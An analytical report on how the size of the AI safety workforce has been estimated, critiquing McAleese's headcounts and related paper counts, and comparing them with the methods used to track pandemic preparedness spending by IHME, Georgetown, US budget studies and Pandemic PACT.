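The 85 technical staff that McAleese listed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are part of his count of the whole field, which he has done twice. In 2022 he estimated 400 full-time equivalents (FTE), with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and strategy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The estimate almost tripled in three years, but a good part of the rise comes from differences between the two counts.

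### From staff pages to a growth curve

McAleese started with a list of organisations, which in 2025 he found using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool. He looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents. For the big companies, he looked at research agendas and tried to count the teams working full-time on safety. The 2022 count was more careful in one respect, because he gave every organisation a lower and an upper bound, whereas the 2025 tables have a single number for each.

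To estimate headcount in past years, he assumed that each organisation had been its present size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, has 30 FTE in the technical table, so it adds 30 to every year from then on. He then summed the organisations for each year and fitted a curve. For technical staff, the best fit was exponential growth of 21% a year. For non-technical staff, a straight line fitted well, which he describes as growth of about 30% a year. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls as the field gets bigger, and it isn't clear which years the 30% refers to.

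For DeepMind at the end of 2016, McAleese's series has at least seven times as many people as the three to four FTE in the 2017 spending review. A reader who had been around in 2015 thought the series' total for that year, around 50, was also too high, and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation at 1 FTE and let it grow steadily, though that would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off.

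### Several growth rates for the same field

The two published totals imply faster growth than the fitted curves do. Going from 300 to 600 technical staff in three years is 26% a year, and going from 100 to 500 non-technical staff is 71% a year. McAleese's own tables allow at least two other calculations. One uses only the 2025 list and adds up the organisations that already existed in 2022. The other follows only the organisations that appear on both lists.

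| Method | Technical, % a year | Non-technical, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded totals from the 2022 and 2025 counts | 26 | 71 |
| McAleese's fitted curves for 2010 to 2025 | 21 | 30 |
| 2025 list only, 2022 to 2025 | 16 | 18 |
| Organisations on both lists, 2022 to 2025 | 4 | 30 |

The 2025 list gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical staff for 2022. The non-technical figure is more than three times the 86 that McAleese counted that year, which he rounded to 100. Some of the 294 were hired later but are included because each organisation's size is assumed to be constant over time. Others worked at organisations he hadn't listed.

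More than a quarter of the apparent growth in the non-technical tables comes from wider coverage rather than hiring. The tables rise by 403 FTE between the two counts, from 86 to 489. Organisations founded since 2022 account for 195 of that, and growth at the 12 organisations on both lists accounts for another 90. The remaining 118 come from wider coverage. This figure is the 128 FTE at 13 organisations that existed in 2022 but had no row in that year's non-technical table, minus 10 FTE that the earlier count had put under "other".

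The definition also seems to have loosened. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and excluded problems such as bias. The 2025 table includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, at 15 FTE each, whose interests go well beyond catastrophic risk. The largest entry is the European AI Office, at 50 FTE, a tenth of the non-technical total.

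On the technical side, the 4% comes from 19 groups whose combined staff grew from 193 FTE to 215. Anthropic and Apart Research, a non-profit, added 51 between them. The other 17 fell from 174 to 145, a drop about equal to the 2022 staff of three of those groups that later closed or gave up technical work. Every entry is a guess, so this could well be partly an artefact, but it suggests that new organisations supplied most of the field's growth.

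The 2022 count is also uncertain. Its lower bounds for technical staff add up to 99 and its upper bounds to 558. Reaching 604 in 2025 would have taken growth of 83% a year from 99, or 3% a year from 558. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, because it assumes that McAleese's guesses were all too high or all too low. For non-technical staff, one reader argued in 2022 for about 55. McAleese cut several entries in response, but the total stayed well above that. Growth from 55 to 500 would be 109% a year.

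The fitted curves aren't comparable with each other either. In 2022 McAleese fitted growth of 28% a year to technical staff, and his model predicted 484 people for 2025. The 2025 count was 604, which is 25% higher, yet the new curve rises by only 21% a year. The main reason is probably that he changed how he estimated past headcounts. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding. He later assumed a constant size instead, which puts more people in the early years and makes the curve flatter. Comparing the two rates would therefore suggest that growth had slowed, even though the 2025 count was higher than predicted.

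### OpenAI's departures in 2024

McAleese counts 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI in every year since 2016, so the series does not show the departures in 2024. In August of that year, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within months. Goldman's source, the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most economically valuable work) and only about 16 remained. Those who left included Jan Leike and two co-founders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman.

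Kokotajlo's figures are a former employee's recollection. He resigned in April, so he must have relied on others for some of the later departures. In the statement Goldman quotes, OpenAI defends its safety record but gives no headcount. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. But his 16 is close to McAleese's 15 for the following year, so at least his final figure looks plausible.

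The 2022 count, meanwhile, had 20 people at OpenAI. Comparing the two dated lists shows a fall that the series built from the later one has lost. The same thing happened in the other direction at organisations that grew:

| Organisation | 2022, as counted in 2022 | 2022, as filled in from the 2025 list | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 10 | 10 |
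| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Apart Research | 4 | 30 | 30 |

If every organisation on the list lost half its staff in 2026 and McAleese counted again in the same way, he would enter the lower numbers for all past years too. The whole curve would drop by half but still show growth of about 21% a year.

The series can fall only when an organisation closes. The technical table lists three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, Sam Bowman's research group at New York University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with 25 FTE in total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute didn't shut down, and the non-technical table lists it as an advocacy group dating from 2024, with 5 FTE. Part of its recorded closure is therefore a change of work. Organisations founded in 2024 have 83 FTE, which more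 than offsets the loss.

Better records for OpenAI would have changed the estimated total for the field only slightly. A loss of 14 people is about 2% of the technical field, and some of them may have moved to other safety teams and so stayed in the field. Such a cut is noticeable only if compilers publish yearly figures for each organisation as well as the total.

A reader thought the curves were starting to flatten in 2025. McAleese replied that it was only September, so his list did not yet include all of that year's new organisations. The five it does include employ 24 people, compared with 83 at the 15 founded in 2024. His explanation is reasonable, but a real slump in new organisations would look the same at first, so another count is needed to tell which it is.

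### What readers corrected

Readers found mistakes in both directions. The first version of the 2025 analysis listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese removed the duplicate, and the current version gives Apart 30 FTE and the technical field 604, down from 620. (The bottom row of the table still has an older total.)

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, said that it had about 18 technical FTE, where McAleese had 10. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where McAleese had 30. McAleese had put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, at 25, but a staff member there said that its work covered a very broad range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of it was relevant, which would be about 6 FTE. Counting DeepMind as 40, the three changes would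 raise the technical count by 18 and lower the non-technical count by 19, reducing the total by one.

McAleese accepted the point about the Cambridge centre and said he could lower the figure, though the table still lists 25. He said he had tried to guess what fraction of each non-technical organisation worked on AI safety, and might have guessed too high in some cases.

The Berkeley researcher's more serious objection was that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Plenty of academics work on safety, some of them full-time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. Some staff at safety organisations don't work on safety, but the researcher expected this overcount to be much smaller than the undercount. The list also omitted many Chinese groups, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. McAleese agreed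 that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. Someone who divides their time between testing language models and developing alignment methods would not appear in his count, and he said he might add an "other" category for such people.

The 2022 count put 80 FTE, more than a quarter of its technical total, in an "other" row. These were mostly independent researchers, students and people in training programmes who had posted on an online forum about alignment. The 2025 technical table has no such row. It includes some training programmes and a couple of individuals, but an independent researcher who belonged in the 2022 count could easily be missing from it.

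One reader was also surprised at how few people McAleese counted at Anthropic and DeepMind. McAleese said that he included teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and that he might be underestimating companies that were growing quickly or had many staff who worked on safety part of the time. This is presumably one reason Olson's count of 373 safety staff at four companies is so much higher. The non-technical table has no row for Anthropic.

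Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for past years. The 2025 version put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at more than 100, while the 2022 version put it at fewer than 50. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had already been in the field for years, and that if the pattern held, the current figure was too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese gave two other explanations, that he had included more organisations and that he had switched to the constant-size assumption.

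His second explanation is correct but incomplete. It accounts for much of the change in 2016, when DeepMind's figure alone rose by a large amount. But including more organisations is what the reader was describing. If he keeps finding older organisations that earlier counts missed, the latest total will always be too low. Applying the reader's correction to all 1,100 people gives 1,650 to 2,200, although the reader was referring only to technical staff.

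### 80,000 Hours and the missing count for 2026

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives an even higher estimate of "a few thousand people" now working on major AI risks. It cites McAleese's figure of 1,100 but says this may be an undercount because it includes only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. According to Qureshi's *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025), the article came out in 2025 and replaced one from 2022.

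The article doesn't break down its estimate of a few thousand, so the estimate is more an informed impression than a count. It also includes some people who don't focus on AI systems that might seek power, as 80,000 Hours notes. Still, the reason for going above 1,100 is good, and the Berkeley researcher had independently made the same argument.

The number can mislead when used to measure growth. 80,000 Hours presents it alongside its own 2022 estimate of 300 people working on catastrophic risks. Going from 300 to, say, 3,000 in three years would be growth of 115% a year. But 80,000 Hours had already raised the 2022 estimate to 400 in December of that year, and said this was because it had a better estimate, not because the field had grown.

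80,000 Hours reached that estimate of 400 by taking the geometric mean of three figures, which dampens the effect of the highest. A database of AI safety organisations gave 347 FTE, an adaptation of someone else's estimate gave 680, and McAleese's 2022 tables gave 348 after small changes. The second figure was higher mainly because it tried to include academics. Since one of the three figures comes from McAleese's data, the estimate of 400 is not independent confirmation of his total.

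80,000 Hours estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 2,357. The article doesn't say whether the newer "few thousand" includes people in operations, recruitment and fundraising. If it does, the right starting point for 2022 is 1,200, and growth to 3,000 would be 36% a year.

There seems to be no full count for 2026. A review of the AI safety job market from that spring listed a reliable headcount among the things nobody had published. It forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships in AI safety during the year, around four times McAleese's whole technical workforce. Most of them can't be in a count like his yet, and many will not find a job in the field. If a quarter of them found one and nobody left, the number of technical staff would roughly double.

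The individual figures available for 2026 suggest that the 2025 tables are out of date, too low, or both. McAleese listed 50 technical FTE at the UK's AI Security Institute, but the government's latest annual report lists more than 100 technical staff there.

*Methodology*, the notes to a yearly review of technical AI safety research, puts the field's growth at around 20% a year but doesn't show a calculation. The figure may simply repeat McAleese's 21%. The review's own size would be a poor measure of growth, because its compilers say both that the field has grown and that they "looked harder". It had about 200 links to papers and other work in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers also guess in the 2025 review that more than 500 FTE, "in some sense", work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs, mostly in company teams that turn raw models into products. That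 category alone is nearly as big as McAleese's technical total, though a narrow count may exclude much of it.

### Papers and Google Scholar profiles

Research papers are dated, so one can count them for past years without assuming that anything stayed constant. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks publications in new areas of technology. Its *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, with yearly output growing by 315% over the period. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which ETO published a year later, found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. Both growth figures work out to 33% a year. Safety's share of all AI research stayed at about 2% in both editions because the rest of AI research was growing about as fast.

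ETO deliberately defines AI safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do what they are supposed to "with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The definition includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. Staff labelled some articles by hand. The team labelled many more using keywords and other rules, then trained a model on that second set to sort the rest. The 45,000 articles average 7,500 a year. McAleese's 600 technical staff would each have had to write about a dozen a year to produce them all, so most of the authors must be people he didn't count.

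Policy research rarely meets ETO's definition, so the paper count can't be used to check the non-technical half of McAleese's total, which grew faster than the technical half. The data also cover only public research with an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

A share reported as "about 2%" could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, so it could rise by two-thirds without the reported figure changing. Each figure also covers six years, five of which overlap with the previous edition, so even a sharp fall in the latest year would barely change it.

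The newest edition also has a series break. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes a new period of 2019–2024, more accurate data on authors' employers, and a new classification of research fields. The American share of safety articles fell from 30% in the previous edition to 21%, and the number of American articles fell from roughly 13,500 to 11,829. ETO also reports that American output grew by 66% over the new period, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. The fall therefore almost certainly comes from the changes in the data.

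The country figures support the complaint about missing Chinese groups. ETO attributes 12% of safety articles to authors in China, whose output grew 365% between 2019 and 2024. McAleese's technical table lists one research group in China, at Peking University, with 10 FTE, or less than 2% of the total. ETO's broader definition may explain some of the difference, but its figure excludes work published only in Chinese, so China's true share could be higher than 12%.

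A narrower paper count shows a steep rise. Volunteers had an AI model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at three large machine-learning conferences since 2019, and kept fairness, explainability and general reliability in separate categories. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. This can be consistent with ETO's flat 2%, because ETO's broad definition includes several established subjects and its second edition stops at 2023, before the steepest part of the rise.

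The volunteers also looked for links between the papers and known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links for 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but for only 150 of 954 in 2026. They think they missed about a tenth of the links, far too few to explain the drop in the share with links. Most of the recent growth in published safety research therefore seems to come from outside the organisations that McAleese lists. His count could miss a surge in safety work among academics, and would also miss the decline if they later moved to other topics.

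For non-technical work, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* offers a check using Google Scholar profiles, where researchers choose their own topic tags. McAleese found 45 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. That is growth of at least 88% a year, compared with 71% from his two totals. But anyone can add the tag, including someone who has already studied technology law for 20 years. It also covers all AI governance, most of which has little to do with catastrophic risk. And few people are likely to remove the tag when they change subject, so the count could keep rising for some time after researchers began to leave the field.

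Career histories would be better for spotting departures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recently estimated the size of the American workforce that develops AI. It defined that work, trained a model to recognise matching roles in job adverts from 2010 to February 2026, and then used a large set of employee profiles. Such profiles usually show when each job began and ended. With a definition of safety work, the same approach could correctly date OpenAI's departures to 2024, if job titles were specific enough to distinguish safety researchers from other researchers.

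## How pandemic preparedness spending is tracked

Pandemic preparedness spending, like AI safety spending, is hard to add up. Preparedness means getting ready to detect and contain outbreaks, and much of that work serves other purposes too. For example, an office that watches for new viruses also counts ordinary flu cases. Few governments have a budget line for preparedness. Duran-Fernandez (2024), in *Financing for pandemic preparedness and response measures*, reviewed the literature and found that the lack of a formal definition prevents anyone from measuring the funding shortfall accurately.

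Pandemic researchers have the advantage that several teams have tracked preparedness spending for years under written rules. Outsiders can read those rules to see why one tracker counts a project in full and another excludes it.

### Health aid since 1990

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington has the longest series. It estimates how much donors have given each year since 1990 to improve health in low- and middle-income countries, and how much of that went to pandemic preparedness.

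IHME's *Financing Global Health 2023* (2024) takes most of its data on donor governments from an OECD database in which donors describe each aid project in a common format. IHME adds the accounts of UN agencies, the tax returns of American charities, and unpublished records that organisations send on request, such as the World Bank's record of payments for each project.

IHME records where the money came from, which agency passed it on and which country received it. This makes double counting easier to remove. If a government gives $10 million to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines, and Gavi spends it in Kenya, the money appears in both the government's records and Gavi's. IHME removes it from the government's projects and counts it when Gavi pays it out, still listing the government as the source.

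IHME uses a computer to search project titles and descriptions for keywords in nine languages, then splits each project's money among health areas in proportion to their matches. In IHME's example, a $1,000 project matches three keywords for HIV and two for tuberculosis, so $600 goes to HIV and $400 to tuberculosis. IHME counts preparedness as part of aid for health systems and gives it its own keywords, such as "pandemic preparedness" and "outbreak response". For some agencies, IHME uses budget headings instead. For example, it assigns half of WHO's "outbreak and crisis response" to preparedness and half to other infectious diseases.

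Whether a project is counted therefore depends heavily on how its description is worded. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition of preparedness aid that can include training for laboratory staff, but its search would miss such training if the description contained none of the preparedness keywords. The narrow definition of AI safety has the same weakness. An agency that added "pandemic preparedness" to the description of an old project after COVID-19 would raise the preparedness total without spending more.

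IHME tries to count disbursements, but many older records contain only commitments. It estimates disbursements from these commitments based on how quickly each donor paid for its completed projects. Suppose a donor typically pays 90% of what it commits to three-year projects, with 30% of that total paid in the first year, 40% in the second and 30% in the third. IHME would then convert a $10 million commitment into payments of $2.7 million, $3.6 million and $2.7 million. The 2017 review of AI safety spending used an assumed payment schedule instead.

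The early years need a much bigger adjustment. Before 1996, the project database covered well under 10% of donors' commitments, so IHME scales up the recorded projects to match a more complete total. Each project can count for more than ten times its real size. That may be fine for health aid as a whole, but a single preparedness project in 1993 could look like a large programme, and if the database missed a project, it could look as if donors had neglected preparedness.

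Figures for the newest years are also estimates, because donors take time to report their payments. If a donor usually pays out 90% of its health aid budget and has budgeted $500 million, IHME can enter $450 million until the actual figure arrives. To divide recent money among health areas, IHME tested more than 40 statistical models on data up to 2010 and checked their predictions for 2011 and 2012. The model it chose uses time as its only predictor, so the first estimates could miss a sudden shift of money into preparedness by a donor whose total health budget stayed the same.

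IHME also revises its methods between editions. Micah and colleagues added keywords for preparedness and cut the share of WHO's membership dues they counted to 76%, because WHO also serves rich countries. Taking the whole series from one edition avoids mixing old and new rules, but it may not remove every inconsistency between years. For example, IHME previously estimated charities' health spending from a survey of a sample, but for 2019 and 2020 it used project descriptions in tax returns. Part of any jump in 2019 could come from that change.

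Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (September 2025) reports that IHME's 2025 edition included a preliminary figure for 2025 itself. IHME can therefore report a fall in total health aid before the year is over, at least when donors announce the cuts in their budgets. It is unclear whether a 2026 edition has been published.

### Aid records tagged by capacity

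Georgetown University's Global Health Security Tracking site launched in 2017 with grants from Open Philanthropy and the Skoll Foundation. It tracks international payments from each funder to each recipient. Its main source is a public registry of aid data in the IATI format, to which more than 600 organisations contribute (Georgetown GHS Tracking, *Technical Appendix*, 2024).

The registry holds about a million projects. The Georgetown team selected those in 20 sectors, such as infectious disease control, basic nutrition and family planning, plus WHO's own activities and anything the team identified as emergency response. It also collected records from other sources, including reports to the Biological Weapons Convention and company press releases.

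The categories come from the Joint External Evaluation, a WHO tool for assessing how well a country can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. Georgetown used an edition with 19 capacities, ranging from food safety to border control. A text search assigns the projects in the registry to these capacities. For example, a project with "vacc" in its description goes under immunisation, and one with "lab" goes under national laboratories.

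Terms like "vacc" work only if the search matches parts of words, which can also produce irrelevant matches. "Plan" is one of the terms for the preparedness capacity, so the search would presumably also catch family planning projects. The Georgetown GHS Tracking team supervised the search but routinely reviewed the tags only for projects with payments above $100 million, so many errors could remain in the tags for smaller projects.

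Emergency response spending has its own tags, based on the project's title and the date of each payment. If the title contains "ebola", payments made in 2014–2016 count towards the West African epidemic, and those made in 2018–2020 count towards the later one in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Separating response from preparedness helps in studying panic and neglect, because response money should fall when an outbreak ends, while a fall in preparedness money is more worrying.

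To remove duplicates, Georgetown GHS Tracking excluded records that the registry had flagged and compared the rest with its other sources. When two sources described the same payment, it generally kept the more detailed or recent record. It also kept a list of everything it removed so the decisions can be checked. WHO's emergency fund is an exception, because the dataset includes both what donors paid into the fund and what the fund paid out.

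The tracker leaves out commitments and donations of goods or staff time. If the press reported an emergency commitment, the team waited for an official record of payment before including it. Some judgements were rougher. In one database without payment dates, the team treated completed projects as paid and active ones as commitments. In another source, it spread each project's money evenly over the project's duration. The team did not adjust for inflation.

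*Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) analysed the payments from 2016 to 2022. Only a little over half of the preparedness money matched one of the 19 capacities. Much of the rest went to work that the team considered supportive of health security, such as HIV programmes and basic nutrition, so the total covers much more than "preparedness" suggests.

Georgetown last updated the data in December 2022. The site remains available, but it can't show whether donors kept up their spending after the emergency.

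### One laboratory under two trackers

Take an invented donor that pays $10 million to upgrade a national laboratory. The laboratory tests hospital patients and would also test samples during an outbreak. The donor files the project under medical services and has to write a short description of it. Here is what three possible descriptions would add to each tracker, in millions of dollars:

| Project description | IHME, preparedness | Georgetown, by capacity |
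|---|---|---|
| Laboratory strengthening for routine care | 0 | 10 for laboratories |
| Laboratory strengthening for routine care and outbreak response | 5 | 10 for laboratories |
| Laboratory strengthening, staff training and surveillance for routine care and outbreak response | 2.5 | 10 each for laboratories, workforce and surveillance |

The IHME column assumes that each matching phrase receives an equal share of the money. IHME's published example divides money between diseases, so IHME may treat preparedness within health systems somewhat differently.

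The amount IHME counts as preparedness spending on the same laboratory depends on how the project is described. With the first description, IHME counts none, because "laboratory strengthening" is a keyword for health systems in general. The second adds "outbreak response", so IHME counts half of the money as preparedness. The third mentions two more kinds of general health-system work, which reduces the preparedness share to a quarter.

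Georgetown's search finds "lab" in all three descriptions and counts the full $10 million. In the third, it also finds "train" and "surveil". Robertson and colleagues count the whole payment under every capacity it supports, so adding up the capacities gives $30 million for a $10 million project. This is reasonable for estimating how much money goes to projects that involve laboratories, but not for calculating a total across capacities.

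For a laboratory like this one, IHME's zero is too low and Georgetown's $10 million is probably too high, since most of the tests would be routine. IHME staff drew a similar distinction in Think Global Health's *Funding Pandemic Preparedness*, finding that less than 1% of health aid in 2019 was specifically for preparedness but about 20% could affect a country's ability to contain a pandemic. Choosing between those figures is much like choosing between narrow and broad definitions of AI safety. The same choice helps explain why Georgetown's average yearly total for preparedness is dozens of times IHME's figure for 2019.

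Either method could still show a trend if donors kept describing their projects in the same way. But they may start using different words after a crisis, when calling a project "preparedness" attracts more money.

### US federal budgets

The US government doesn't keep an official total of its health security spending, which covers pandemics as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so researchers have published their own counts in the journal *Health Security*. They pick out the relevant programmes from federal agencies' budgets and sort them into fixed categories.

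Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, summarise the count for fiscal year 2017. The programmes were spread over at least ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation, which also fund AI safety work. The money was divided roughly as follows:

| Category | Share of health security funding |
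|---|---|
| General preparedness and programmes for several hazards | More than 50% |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | 20% |
| Biosecurity (against bioterrorism) | 13% |
| Pandemic flu and emerging diseases | 10% |
| Chemical threats | 3% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so each programme's money appears to go into only one category. This avoids the overlap among Georgetown's capacities. Measuring budgets at the federal level also avoids double-counting money that is passed on to the states.

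The total depends on which categories count as pandemic preparedness. The category with "pandemic" in its name has only 10% of the money, but adding biosecurity and general preparedness raises the share to more than 73%. Fox News used this wider definition when it analysed the count for fiscal year 2019 and left out only the nuclear and chemical categories.

Fox News also left out the figure for 2019, because it was the president's request and not actual or estimated spending. That was sensible, since Congress can overrule a request, as it did with NIST's for 2026. Watson and Watson warned of a fall of almost $800 million in 2017, but their total came from a paper published in 2016, so the fall was presumably still a proposal. A later edition would replace it with what Congress approved. The newest year in each count is therefore the most likely to change.

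These counts measure budgets, while the aid trackers measure commitments and disbursements. Each count uses the same categories, so a reader can follow one category over time. The count for fiscal year 2019 came out in 2018, and it isn't clear whether anyone has done another since.

Watson and Watson proposed that the government take over part of this tracking. Agencies would label their health security programmes when preparing their budgets, and the White House budget office would add up the spending. Similar labels would help track AI safety spending, though agencies might apply them too broadly if safety became popular with Congress.

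### Research grants

Pandemic PACT tracks only grants for research on diseases that could cause pandemics. Unlike the aid trackers, it isn't limited to money for poorer countries. The hypothetical laboratory upgrade would probably not be counted unless it was part of a research project.

Some funders send their data directly to the team, which searches grant databases and websites for data on the others. *A protocol for a living mapping review of global research funding* lists search terms such as "surveillance and novel pathogens" and describes software that automates the searches. The team then converts the records to a common format and loads them into a database.

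*Gaps in the global health research landscape for mpox*, which used the tracker, describes how the team sorts grants. The tracker includes grants from 2020 onwards and has 12 broad research areas, each with subcategories. People and machine-learning software label the grants, and at least two trained coders check every record. No tracker of AI safety grants is as thorough, since Trace relies mostly on AI for its labels.

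The funding totals include only known commitments, and some grants have no published amount. Furst and colleagues report the percentage of each funder's grants that have published amounts, which shows where the totals are most incomplete. If a funder began publishing amounts it had kept private, its known funding would rise even if it gave no more than before.

Because new data can change the totals at any time, Furst and colleagues archived the dataset behind their review separately from the live one. Readers can compare the two to see whether a trend changed because funders gave more or because the team found older grants. The AI safety funder bulletin lacks an archived version of this kind.

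An earlier tracker of COVID-19 research shows why it is useful to keep dated versions of a dataset. According to *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects*, its team sent funders a template spreadsheet and searched online databases for terms such as "coronavirus". The team also looked for new funders among the collaborators of those it already knew, and regularly checked for duplicates. The project's final update came after 27 months. As a search like this improves, it can find grants it had missed, so the total can grow for a while even after funders stop making new ones.

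Pandemic PACT was still online in November 2026, with its data free to reuse.

### Countries' own spending

Figures for aid and research grants leave out most of what countries spend on their own preparedness. *Estimating country-level spending on pandemic preparedness* (Chawla and Schmunis, 2024) says that most countries don't routinely measure this spending, because there is no agreement on what counts as preparedness and budgets have no category for it. The paper proposes three ways to measure it.

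One way to track preparedness spending is to add preparedness codes to government accounts. A finance officer would attach a code to each payment, which would record actual spending and make it easy to search later. But governments would have to change their systems and train staff, and the codes would not cover earlier years.

A survey can recover some data on past spending. The World Bank has a survey tool that ministries and agencies use to report their spending in each area of the Joint External Evaluation. Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam have used it. The tool counts all spending on work specific to health security, such as strengthening specialised laboratories. For work that only partly helps, such as veterinary services, experts decide what share to count. The 2017 review of AI safety spending treated organisations only partly focused on AI safety in a similar way.

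The third option uses health accounts, which more than 100 countries already compile. These divide health spending by who pays, who provides the care and what the money is for. Chawla and Schmunis tested them in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam by comparing them with earlier estimates of preparedness spending. About 60–70% of the spending on functions such as immunisation and surveillance seemed to be for preparedness, along with 10–12% of spending on administration and less than 2% of other health spending.

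Those shares can turn an ordinary health account into an estimate. For an invented country, in millions of dollars:

| Function | Total spending | Preparedness share | Preparedness spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunisation and surveillance | 100 | 60–70% | 60–70 |
| Administration | 200 | 10–12% | 20–24 |
| Everything else | 2,000 | 0–2% | 0–40 |
| **Total** | **2,300** | | **80–134** |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the category with the lowest share, because it is so large. If hospital costs pushed "everything else" up to $4,000 million, the upper estimate would rise by another $40 million even if no new preparedness work took place. Estimating AI safety spending as a fixed share of a research council's budget has the same flaw.

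Chawla and Schmunis could not get reliable detail from the accounts. The accounts record all immunisation, while the Joint External Evaluation assesses whether a country can deliver vaccines everywhere and respond to new diseases. Many countries also combine surveillance with public communication. Chawla and Schmunis still think the accounts are worth adapting, partly because past spending can be estimated from them fairly quickly and cheaply. These estimates would use records made at the time, unlike the backcast of AI safety staff.

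International organisations have since produced much broader estimates. OECD's *Smart spending to combat global health threats* combines several data sources to cover 2016 to 2022. OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* puts spending in member countries at $101 a person in 2023, including some immunisation programmes and national laboratories. Center for Global Development's *Financing for Future Pandemics* uses OECD and WHO data to put worldwide spending at $230 billion in 2022. But much of this may be ordinary health care. In slides for WHO, Chalkidou warns that some preparedness spending overlaps with, rather than adds to, spending on universal health coverage.

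### Compared with the AI safety estimates

The aid trackers' biggest advantage is that donors already report to shared databases. IHME and Georgetown can start from similar project records even if they disagree about whether a laboratory counts as pandemic preparedness. AI safety funders each publish their own grant lists, if they publish any, so anyone estimating the total has to reconcile names, dates and amounts before deciding what to count.

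Paid staff help too. *Financing Global Health 2025* (Apeagyei, Barış and colleagues, 2025) has at least 11 authors, and staff at donor organisations answered their questions. The Gates Foundation funded the study by Micah and colleagues. A person compiling AI safety grants in their spare time can't easily check thousands of records or persuade funders to share unpublished ones.

But a tracker can also lose its funding. Of the four, only Pandemic PACT is clearly still active in 2026. Georgetown's data stop in 2022, the latest *Health Security* count that is easy to find covers fiscal year 2019, and IHME's latest confirmed edition is from 2025.

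| Feature | IHME | Georgetown | *Health Security* counts | Pandemic PACT | AI safety estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses public budgets | Yes, for recent aid | No, uses payment records | Yes, US federal | No, uses grant records | Some, mainly British and American |
| Shared reporting standard | Yes, the OECD's | Yes, mainly IATI's | No, agencies' own budgets | No, the team standardises the data | No |
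| Fixed categories | Yes, with revisions | Yes, 19 capacities | Yes | Yes, 12 research areas | No, they vary by compiler |
| Separates commitments from disbursements | Yes, estimates payments where necessary | Yes, counts only payments | No, counts budgets | No, counts commitments | Rarely |
| Yearly repetition | Yearly figures, revised in new editions | Yearly figures for 2014–2022 | Yearly figures, at least to 2019 | Continuous updates | Occasional, with changing methods |
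| Paid staff | Yes | Yes, while grants lasted | Academic researchers, funding unclear | Trained research team | Mixed, including volunteers |
| Publishing in 2026 | Unclear, latest confirmed edition 2025 | No, last update December 2022 | Unclear, latest known count for 2019 | Yes | Yes, but no single series |

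## What the pandemic records show and miss

Funding for pandemic preparedness jumps after outbreaks, but the emergency money usually disappears within a year or two. Annual budgets change more slowly and sometimes grow after the emergency money has gone.

### American funding for preparedness abroad

The clearest yearly figures come from KFF, an American health policy research group, because it lists emergency (supplemental) money separately. Subtracting that money from the total leaves the base, or regular budget. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* covers money for building other countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, but not vaccine research or the direct cost of fighting outbreaks. The figures below are rounded and in millions of dollars.

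| Fiscal year | Base | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 366 | 0 | 366 |
| 2014 | 499 | 0 | 499 |
| 2015 | 433 | 909 (Ebola) | 1,342 |
| 2016 | 407 | 146 (Zika) | 552 |
| 2017 | 364 | 0 | 364 |
| 2018 | 412 | 100 (unspent Ebola money) | 512 |
| 2019 | 466 | 38 (unspent Ebola money) | 504 |
| 2020 | 538 | 0 | 538 |
| 2021 | 675 | 1,000 (COVID-19) | 1,675 |
| 2022 | 1,241 | 0 | 1,241 |
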